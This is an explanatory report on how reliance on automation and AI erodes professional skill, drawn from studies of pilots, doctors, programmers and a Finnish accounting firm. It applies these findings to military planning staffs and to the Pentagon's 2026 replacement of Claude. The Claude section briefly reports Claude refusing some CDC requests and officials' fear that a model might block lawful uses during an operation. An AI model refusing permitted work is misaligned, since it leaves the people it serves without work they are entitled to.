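A skill practised until it is automatic needs little conscious recall. A pilot who sees the wings tilt levels them without working out how, and sees at once whether the correction worked. To keep track of a route, however, the pilot has to remember the next step, hold several numbers in mind and notice when one of them no longer fits. If the pilot forgets a step, it may not show for several minutes.

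Research on skill decay broadly supports this account. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* summarises earlier work in which skills decayed more when tasks demanded more mental effort and less physical activity, and applies this finding to Casner's pilots. It also notes that people can stop practising one part of a task while they continue with the rest. This is likely in a headquarters, where an officer might brief the commander every morning but not have calculated a unit's fuel needs for a year.

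The broadest recent evidence on how fast skills decline is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports. It covers skills with a physical component, such as operating equipment or carrying out a procedure. People who stopped using such a skill lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed they had gained after about thirteen. For example, someone who had improved from 40% to 80% accuracy in training would on average be back at 60% after six and a half months. These figures do not apply directly to planning, which has almost no physical component. If mental skills do fade faster, a planner would lose half of the gain in accuracy sooner than that, but the rate also depends on how complex the task is and how much occasional practice people get.

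Aviation rules already make some allowance for skills fading without practice. According to Werfelman, US pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone when navigating by sight. To fly on instruments, which takes more thought, they can be inactive for no more than six months. The difference reflects a 1971 experiment in which pilots' hand-eye skills survived four months without practice much better than their thinking skills.

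### What this predicts for staff officers

Nearly all staff work is thinking, so very little of it uses the more durable kind of skill. If officers resemble these pilots, those who have relied on an AI planner for a year would still know the steps of the planning process, the format of an order and the general principles of attack and defence. They would have more trouble collecting the right facts, combining them and estimating whether a plan can work, all of which a running estimate requires.

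Such a staff could produce a plan that looks sound but rests on bad numbers. Suppose the plan has a supply column covering 120 kilometres in three hours of darkness, which requires an average of 40 kilometres an hour without stopping. A planner who is out of practice could do that division but might not think to, while one who does this work regularly would probably question the figure at once.

Staffs have some advantages over the people in these experiments. They usually have hours where a pilot has seconds or minutes, so slow recall does less damage, and they can look up march rates and fuel consumption in a manual. They also work in teams, whereas Volz's students worked alone and the copilot in Casner's study carried out instructions but offered no advice. In a headquarters, a logistics officer can catch an operations officer's mistake, unless the logistics officer has also left the calculations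 to the AI.

A planning staff's task is harder in other ways. A heading calculation has one right answer, and a pilot flying a published approach follows set steps. A planning staff must choose among several workable plans against an enemy who is trying to upset all of them. None of these experiments measured whether that kind of judgement fades, or followed the same people through years of using automation. Volz's students were away from the slide rule for eight weeks, and Casner tested his veterans only once.

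Faded skills can also come back quickly. Lubold and colleagues found that the returning pilots' memory improved over the seven scenarios as they got used to the work again. An experienced staff that lost its AI would probably plan better on the third day than on the first, so a few days' warning could help a good deal.

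## Doctors and programmers tested without AI

The pilots and students in the aviation studies had used conventional automation, but two more recent studies tested people who had used AI and then had to work without it. In Poland, experienced doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after their clinics introduced it, which may be a case of skill decay. At Anthropic, an AI developer, researchers found a failure to learn: programmers who used AI to work with an unfamiliar tool understood it less well afterwards than programmers who had no AI. The programming result is more convincing because it comes from a randomised experiment. The Polish result has several other possible explanations, and studies in Norway and Japan found no such loss.

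### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look in the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well doctors do this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. The rate also depends on the patients, because men and older people are more likely to have adenomas.

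Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a trial, the clinics used the software on some days and not on others, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared the unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the clinics adopted AI with those from three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after that, when the doctors were still getting used to the software.

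Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. After it was introduced, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4%. At the old rate they would have found them in about 184, so they may have missed adenomas in roughly 39 patients. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. They found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the extra adenomas they missed were probably mostly less dangerous ones.

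### What else changed at the clinics

Every clinic in the study received the AI, so there was no comparison group without it. The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, which would tend to lower the detection rate, because the doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and only 15% of younger ones. But the share of men rose, which should have raised the rate. The drop in detection remained after Budzyń's team adjusted for age and sex, but they adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest, and they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

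Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier workload may have affected the doctors' performance. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may be more tired. Budzyń's team explains that Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022 and that the clinics used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study. But patients from a waiting list could easily differ from earlier ones in ways the records do not show.

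In the same three months, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Trials generally find that the software raises detection. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become less attentive even with the AI on, or the difference is chance. If the patients had fewer adenomas, part of the fall in the unaided rate was not due to lost skill.

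Five of the 19 doctors account for about two thirds of the shortfall. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the other 14 fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, and Budzyń's team acknowledges that unusually high rates tend to drop back by themselves.

Osmani doubts that anyone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months and suggests that the doctors had changed their habits. The Polish researchers also told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior", and their paper suggests that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. The paper cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on. In a headquarters, a warning that the AI is off might be enough to correct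 a lapse in attention, but rebuilding a lost skill takes practice.

In a letter to the journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their effort to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless unless the AI is unavailable or wrong, and recommend regular periods of work with the AI off. But the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. If their skill did fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it, and practice would need to include something more, such as feedback on what they had missed. Replying to van de Sande and other critics, three of the Polish researchers called their study "hypothesis-generating" and said that trials must determine whether the effect is real.

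### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial has since looked for the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They measured how often an examination found a polyp of at least five millimetres, which doctors can record without laboratory results. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference well within chance. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was about the same as their first.

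Pedersen's team suggests that timing could explain the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once the AI is gone for good. That would help a staff facing weeks without its AI planner more than one that has to produce a plan right away. A simpler explanation is that the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI much, because it had not improved their results.

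*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre in Japan for three years and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them without AI. The unaided detection rate did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. The timing does not explain this result, because these doctors also worked both with and without AI during the same period. However, ordinary experience over three years could have hidden some loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favourable editorial, also notes that the study team included developers of the software.

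*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. That study is a good reason to test experienced planners without their AI, but weak evidence that they will have lost much skill.

None of these studies involved anything like planning. A doctor looking for growths has to spot them on a screen, much as an intelligence officer scans reports for signs that an enemy unit has moved. The software prompts the doctor, who still steers the camera and removes the growth. An AI planner takes over far more of the work, including estimating and combining facts, the skills that seemed most fragile in pilots. The reassuring results from Norway and Japan may therefore not apply to a planning staff.

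### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with something new. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that saw their code and would write the whole solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search.

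Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. Then, without AI, they took a quiz on the seven ideas behind the tasks. They had to find errors, read code and answer questions about how Trio works.

The AI group scored about four points lower out of 27, or 15 percentage points. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, but its chart shows about 65% for the group without AI, which fits the four-point gap better. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

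The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, while the typical AI user ran into one, and some of these errors couldn't be fixed without understanding Trio. Planning by hand probably teaches in a similar way. A lieutenant who schedules the only bridging company for two rivers on the same morning, and has to fix the schedule, will probably check for that mistake in future. A lieutenant who receives a correct schedule from an AI has no such reason to think about it.

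Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial interest in this result, although the assistant in the experiment ran on GPT-4o, a competitor's model. Shen and Tamkin also registered their design and the quiz's grading rules before they began.

### Which ways of using AI preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

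| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

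The twelve people who asked for explanations or concepts throughout averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. The twelve who left writing or fixing the code to the AI averaged 33%. The two people with the highest scores had let the AI write the code, like those in the top row, but then questioned it until they understood more, which took about four and a half minutes longer. A staff could copy them by having a junior officer question the AI about each plan and then explain the plan to a superior without the AI's help.

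Whether this would work is uncertain, because the programmers chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. Anthropic says the analysis does not show that the way they used the AI caused the difference. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using it.

The participants were not really beginners either. Anthropic calls them "mostly junior", but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more. They were more like a captain planning a first river crossing than a lieutenant planning a first operation of any kind. A real beginner has less general knowledge to draw on, so using AI could reduce their learning more. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and the gap in scores might shrink over months of work. No group had help from a human expert for comparison, and a lieutenant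 whose major always supplies the answer may not learn much either.

Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents need even less from the user. Their prediction is plausible because some of the programmers spent several minutes working out what to ask, while an officer who receives finished options within seconds doesn't have to do even that.

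Other evidence on beginners is mixed. Shen and Tamkin describe earlier research in which consultants with no technical background could do data analysis with AI but not once it was taken away. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six Polish doctors. Those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than those who had trained conventionally. The sample is very small, but the result makes some sense, because the software points at a growth while the trainee is looking at the same picture, which gives immediate feedback. A lieutenant who receives a finished plan from an AI gets no such feedback on what they would have missed.

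### Officers who start with AI

Most of today's senior planners resemble the Polish doctors, since they learned the work long before they had AI. In Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost*, a former US deputy assistant secretary of defense describes taking up the post in 2021 with about 25 years of experience to draw on, but expects future national security staff to have used AI at every stage from kindergarten to their first job. American pupils who finish school in 2026 could become lieutenants around 2030 and majors around 2040, when they could be running a plans cell without ever having planned an operation without AI.

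Two days of practice each spring might be enough for a major who once planned by hand, but these officers would never have learned how. An army that wants them as a fallback has to budget for a full course first.

Some officers may also learn the wrong things. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) discuss this danger in medical training and call it mis-skilling, which means acquiring a flawed ability that looks like a real one. They cite an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than no explanation did, and the students' confidence no longer indicated whether they were right. A lieutenant who learns to plan from an AI that underestimates fuel use could likewise repeat the error when planning by hand, and would be harder to identify than one who could not plan.

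An officer's daily work would not reveal either problem. Tsim's team mentions a young doctor whose AI-written notes were flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning in them. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, argues more generally that only performance without AI shows whether a person has learned. A test of the whole staff could also mislead, because two experienced majors might write the entire plan without the captains' help. Commanders would need to test officers individually, and to start while they still have enough planners who trained without AI to set the tasks and judge the answers.

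Practice before using AI might prevent the problem. Even the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study introduced AI, and as a group they showed no loss after they stopped using it. An army could have new officers write plans by hand before giving them an AI planner. However, the trial had no group that started with AI, so it does not show that early practice protected the doctors, and no one has established how many plans a lieutenant would need to write.

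## An accounting firm that switched off its automation

The studies of pilots, doctors and programmers tested individuals, mostly for a few hours at a time. An organisation that loses a system has a larger problem, because it must keep operating while its staff relearn the work. In 2015, a Finnish accounting firm discontinued the software that managed its clients' fixed assets. The accountants could no longer do all of the work correctly by hand, and their skills did not clearly improve until mid-2017. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI, but few other cases show in such detail a team trying to resume intellectual work that a machine had been doing.

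Researchers found the case by chance in November 2016, when they were interviewing the firm's staff about automation in general and three accountants said they were struggling without the software. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) draws on 18 interviews with 16 people, two of whom worked for the software's maker. The last of these interviews was in April 2017. The team went back in 2020, and a fuller account, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), uses 25 interviews. The researchers kept the firm anonymous and gave its employees false names, such as Sue and Amy.

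### The work and the software

The firm had nearly 1,000 employees, and the unit in the study kept the books of other companies. Some were energy companies with complicated fixed assets, which are things a company uses for years, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. Accountants spread the cost of these assets over those years as depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount in its tax return, and somebody has to record the difference. If a power company writes off €50,000 a year for a transformer in its accounts and €80,000 a year for tax, the difference is €30,000 after one year and €60,000 after two. If nobody records it, the balance sheet is wrong, and the error gets harder to trace every year.

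The tax rules change often, and there is little official guidance on how to apply them, so accountants learn this work mostly by doing it. The software took over nearly all of it. An accountant entered the price of an asset and chose a depreciation method, and the software calculated both sets of figures, recorded the difference and produced a report that looked exactly like the tax form. The report also contained answers to questions the tax agency was likely to ask. The vendor updated the software whenever the law changed.

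The two papers differ on how long this lasted. The earlier one gives a figure of over a decade, while the later one dates the software's arrival to 2008, which makes it seven years. The later paper's timeline is more detailed, so seven years is probably right.

### What the accountants could no longer do

In 2015 senior managers decided to move all the firm's accounting onto one standard system. It had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the calculations in Excel. In iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, Rinta-Kahila says management assumed that a fixed-asset accountant "should be able to do this". Frimpong's *AI Debris* (2026) cites this firm to argue that organisations often expect human ability to come back by itself once they withdraw a system.

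The accountants knew about the change beforehand and told the managers which features they wanted in the new system. But they could not give a complete list, because they did not know everything the old software did. The firm left out a function people had called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the one that recorded the depreciation differences. Amy said later that the accountants had not known the software recorded them, or that anyone needed to.

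Some months after the switch, the tax agency and the firm's clients began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences. Sue remembered that it took a year to notice the problem, and according to the 2018 paper, two years of entries were missing. Clients asked how they could trust the firm's figures, and one accountant thought the firm would have faced sanctions if it had not corrected them.

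Everyday work suffered too. Several times the accountants did not know how to calculate or report depreciation. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, had previously done mainly general accounting but now spent most of her time on fixed assets. When Carol, who ran the unit and knew the subject well, asked one accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant replied that they came from the software's report.

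Sue and Amy had the same difficulty for different reasons. Sue had managed fixed assets before the software arrived, but her skills had since decayed. Amy started at about the same time as the software and never learned the harder parts because she never had to do them. While the software ran, both produced correct reports, so a manager could not have told from the results which of them had ever known how to do the work without it.

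Lost skill explains only part of what went wrong. The managers had dropped a function without finding out what it did, and even a well-practised accountant might have assumed the new system still recorded the differences. But someone who had been doing this work by hand would have been much more likely to object when the feature disappeared from the list.

### Why nobody noticed earlier

No one could have seen the loss in the firm's results while the software was running. The reports were correct, the tax agency's once frequent questions had almost stopped, and the accountants had more time for other work. Their knowledge of depreciation could decline without affecting any of this. When asked whether the reliance had worried her, Sue said "there was no danger", because the software worked. Penttinen similarly told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have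 a devastating*, that the system was in a way "too perfect".

The accountants could have kept up their knowledge. The software could display the steps behind any figure at the press of a key, but they rarely looked, and nobody tested what they knew. The vendor ran training courses, but the firm required only one accountant, known as the key user, to attend them and pass the lessons on. Amy often stopped listening in the key user's sessions, since the software would handle any change in the law anyway.

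According to the 2023 paper, the explanations may even have encouraged people to rely on the software, because they knew they could look things up if they needed to. An AI planner that explains its reasoning could have the same effect on officers, who might feel reassured by explanations they never read.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with AI in work closer to military planning. The study followed the first year of an AI tool that drafts radiation treatment for cancer patients, working with 42 doctors, physicists, other planners and administrators. Planning became 15% faster and the plans scored better on a standard measure. After a few months, though, staff began to say that their intuition was "rusting" or that they accepted suggestions they could not explain. The study used qualitative methods, so it did not measure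 how much skill these people lost. Unlike the accountants, they noticed a change while the tool was still working. Asking planners whether they still understand what they approve may therefore give some early warning, but their answers may be unreliable, since the returning pilots felt more confident than they should have.

### How the firm recovered

In 2015 some people still understood fixed assets, but few of them were doing the work. The key user, who had kept up with the rules, disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards. Carol was an expert but had a whole unit to run. John, the team leader, had understood the subject well when he introduced the software, though he later said "our skills had eroded". The vendor's staff had the most complete knowledge.

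The firm therefore paid the vendor's consultants to repair the damage. They used an Excel model to trace the missing differences and produce correct tax reports. The firm also paid them to help with the most difficult cases in its daily work.

Meanwhile, the accountants tried to work out what the software had done. They could still open an offline version and look up the records of long-standing clients. They copied its tax report into Excel and compared the old figures with their own calculations until they understood some of the rules. This was enough for the simpler cases. For the rest, they studied the software's manual and the tax regulations, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law.

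To help its accountants relearn the work, the firm then held workshops where they solved example cases together, and sent them on chamber of commerce courses. Attendance was now compulsory. The accountants also wrote manuals so that the knowledge would no longer depend on one person. One of them described checking tax figures in Excel as "painstaking" but said it made the whole process clear. This comment is some evidence that tedious work can teach people how a task fits together, as Pitts's river crossing also suggested.

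By mid-2017, roughly two years after the switch, the accountants were clearly improving. Neither paper says when they became fully competent again, and the researchers did not measure the accountants' accuracy. Relearning probably took less than two years, because for the first months nobody knew the accountants had anything to relearn.

The accountants had asked for the automatic functions back, but the managers refused at first because they wanted the knowledge in people's heads. Later the firm tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again. Carol also changed the team leader's job. The leader used to tell everyone what was right, but was now supposed to help only when nobody else in the team could.

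A military staff might not be able to recover in the same way. The accountants could call their vendor and open old records, but a headquarters cut off by jamming couldn't call anyone and would have the records only if it had stored them locally. Working backwards from old results is also easier when the software applies fixed rules. An accountant can work out a depreciation formula from 40 results that used it, but 40 old plans from an AI might not reveal why it made the choices it did.

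### How reliance feeds on itself

The 2023 paper explains the loss with a diagram of loops of cause and effect. Some are balancing loops, in which a change sets off effects that counteract it, and others are reinforcing loops, in which a change leads to more of the same.

The diagram starts with a burdensome task. People can do the work attentively and become good at it, which takes time, or hand the task to a machine, which helps at once. Both are balancing loops because each reduces the burden. By attentive work, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mean being aware of the steps in the task, keeping one's knowledge up to date and checking the results.

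Relying on the machine makes people complacent, and they stop working attentively. A change in the tax law shows how this could happen at the firm. The vendor updates the software, and the key user attends a course and explains the new rule to the team. Amy stops listening because the software already applies the rule. When the next report appears, she has less idea what it should contain, so she sends it to the tax agency without checking it. The agency asks about one item, and an accountant copies the answer from the software, as a colleague called Mary said she used to do. The agency is satisfied, so checking seems to have been unnecessary. By the time the law changes again, Amy would have to learn two new rules before she could check a report properly, which gives her even more reason to trust the software.

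The managers were part of a second reinforcing loop. The software let the same number of people do more work, and no problems appeared, so the managers saw no reason to make training compulsory, though this might have interrupted the first loop. The accountants' skill therefore fell further, and doing without the software became harder.

The accountants described how they stopped listening and stopped checking, but the interviews give weaker support to the claim that losing skill made them rely on the software more. Losing skill makes the work harder only for someone who has to do it by hand, and hardly anyone did until 2015. Lack of practice alone might explain much of the loss, without any loop. The researchers also presented the model to two people at each of two other accounting companies, who found it convincing, but these people had received an explanation of it in advance and none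 of them had been at the firm.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why a group may find it hard to go back to working without AI. People in the model either use AI or work by themselves, and they tend to copy whoever is doing better. Their skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a group of experts takes up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once the group has lost its skill, it does not go back as soon as that value drops below 1, because anyone who tries to work alone starts as a beginner. With one set of assumptions, the value had to fall below 0.32 before the group went back. When people relearned twice as fast, they went back at 0.49. How fast they had lost the skill did not affect this threshold.

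These numbers come from assumptions, not data. They do suggest that officers at a headquarters that begins to distrust its AI planner might keep using it even after it had become worse than a competent human staff, because they would no longer be competent to plan without it. At the accounting firm, the managers removed the software.

### Whether the software was worth having

John was frustrated that the firm had dropped the software without an equivalent replacement. He also called the change "a good return to the roots" and said that he could never undervalue know-how. But he thought profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was "the way to go". In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila reports that the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught the team off guard.

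This is a reasonable view. The software produced correct reports for years and saved a lot of tedious work, and the errors began only after the firm removed it. Neither paper gives the hours saved or the cost of the repairs, so we can't tell whether the firm benefited overall. But it could probably have kept most of the benefit by sending every accountant on the courses and having each prepare an occasional report by hand.

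An army might also decide that a better AI planner is worth some loss of skill among its staff. But a division that sends its fuel to the wrong crossing may lose the battle that night, while an accounting firm can correct a balance sheet a year late. A military staff therefore has reason to spend more of the time it saves on maintaining its skills than an accounting firm would.

### How far this applies to a military staff

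The evidence comes from a few people's memories. The researchers counted only four interviewees who had lost skill themselves. The software was already gone when the interviews began, and nobody had tested the accountants before, during or after its use. The researchers also didn't compare the firm with others that dropped similar software without difficulty. Such firms may well exist, but nothing would have drawn researchers to them, and other firms that did have difficulty may have kept quiet about it. The case shows that a competent professional team can lose the ability to do its own work without noticing, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

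AI planners also differ from rule-based software. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Rinta-Kahila says generative AI is the first technology to automate various kinds of thinking and interpretation. If so, officers who rely on it could lose more skill than the accountants did. But officers will at least see some bad plans fail in exercises, whereas accountants seldom notice an error in a report they trust.

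Armies may also be better at maintaining skills. The 2023 paper suggests that outside pressure can make an organisation insist on training, and gives the example of a national defence force that keeps testing its people to remain credible. The paper has no data on any such force, and the tests would help only if people took them without the AI. Armies are also at a disadvantage because officers commonly change posts every two or three years. The accounting firm suffered when its one key user left, and a headquarters that depended on one officer who could still plan by hand would lose that officer at the next routine change of post.

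The accountants remained legally responsible for their reports. A serious mistake could mean a higher tax bill for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant. They still sent off reports they had not checked. So although the Department of War has given an assurance that commanders remain in charge of every decision, and they will therefore answer for a bad plan, this gives little reason to think they will understand it.

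The firm also knew about the change in advance and had no enemy trying to exploit its mistakes, advantages that a military staff may lack. (The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026 is a closer military parallel.) But the warning did not help much, because the accountants did not know what to ask for. A division could easily have its own "luxury feature". If its AI planner had always sent the advance requests for outside support automatically, the officers who took over might write a sound plan without knowing that they now had to send those requests themselves. To prevent this, the staff would need to list everything the planner does while it is still running, including the steps nobody asked it to take.

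## The Pentagon's removal of Claude during the Iran war

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude after a contract dispute in which the government came to distrust the company. The US military therefore had to replace Claude while fighting a war. It turned mainly to other companies' models rather than to human planners, and kept Claude running for about seven months while it brought them in. It could do this because its networks still worked and Anthropic kept supplying Claude. A staff that lost its AI planner to jamming would not have that time to switch.

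### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and allow every lawful use, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and thought existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible.

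The department held that the law and the armed forces should determine how a military tool is used, not the company that sells it. A senior official told Axios that the two exceptions had considerable grey areas (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The official argued that the Pentagon could not negotiate over each use or have Claude unexpectedly block one.

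After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, whether the raid had involved Anthropic's AI. Anthropic called the question routine. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, saw it as a possible threat to the military's access. He warned Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, that the software might go down or refuse to work in the next fight. The "whoa moment" came when the leadership realised that it had no alternative to the software.

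Anthropic probably could not have switched Claude off during an operation. The California court found that the company had no access to the model once it was running on national security systems, and no technical means to enforce its restrictions there. But a model can refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the agency was using the commercial version, not the one for national security work. Michael's worry about refusals therefore had some basis, but it applied to other companies' models too. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

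### From the order to the end of use

Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth announced the same day that he was labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar military contractors from doing business with it. He also said, in a statement quoted in WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*, that Anthropic would continue to provide its services to the department. The war began on 28 February. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon announced it was "effective immediately", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

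The six months ended in late August. Some parts of the military set their own deadlines. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October, about five weeks after the original target, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

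Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of the company under another law, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree. A win for Anthropic would not necessarily bring Claude back, because the California court accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers.

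### What Claude did in the war

Most of the public information is about Maven, mainly its role in targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before it. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. The Decoder, drawing on the Washington Post, reports that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them.

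It is hard to tell how much of this Claude did. Defense One (2026) objects to accounts that treat Claude as the main system rather than one part of a larger one. Work on Maven began seven years before US defence agencies started using Claude, so some of its functions must have worked without Claude. According to the BBC, as summarised by 吳 (2026) in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, Claude helped to sort satellite images and drone footage, identify possible targets and gather intelligence. Palantir had also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build some of Maven's workflows (series of automated tasks).

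Claude's part in planning is even less clear. The Washington Post wrote that AI tools were helping to "plan bombing missions", and other reports said Pentagon leaders used Claude to plan the raid on Maduro. A logistics programmer at the department spoke of a Claude-based system in "many core operational decisions". These descriptions would fit either a model that proposed courses of action or one that looked up facts for officers who then wrote the plan themselves. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted on 5 March that the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using Claude.

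This gap matters because officers who had let Claude draft their plans might have struggled to plan without it. The public record does not show whether any officers had used Claude this way.

### What happened to the work

The best account of the early weeks is a Reuters report of 19 March, carried by Air Force Times and based largely on anonymous officials and contractors. One official said staff were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel to do by hand what Claude had done, including searching large datasets for information. This is the clearest public example of people taking work back from Claude, but the official did not say how much longer the work took or whether staff made more mistakes.

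The staff evidently still knew how to do these searches, which is not very surprising. The military had used Claude for about two years at most, whereas the Finnish accountants had relied on their software for about seven. Searching data is also a much smaller job than planning an operation, and most office workers already know Excel. The example does not show that the same people could have planned a campaign by hand.

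Claude was harder to replace in other work. Developers faced losing the agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Palantir had to put another model into Maven and rebuild parts of its software. Joe Saunders, who runs a company selling security software to the government, said that certifying a new system in place of an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only "months". In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

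The removal took about seven months, so Saunders's estimate was too long for most of this work. A new model inside an already approved system may need less checking than a new system, or the Pentagon may have hurried the process. The Pentagon also had a head start because OpenAI and xAI had agreed by early March to work on classified systems. But it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

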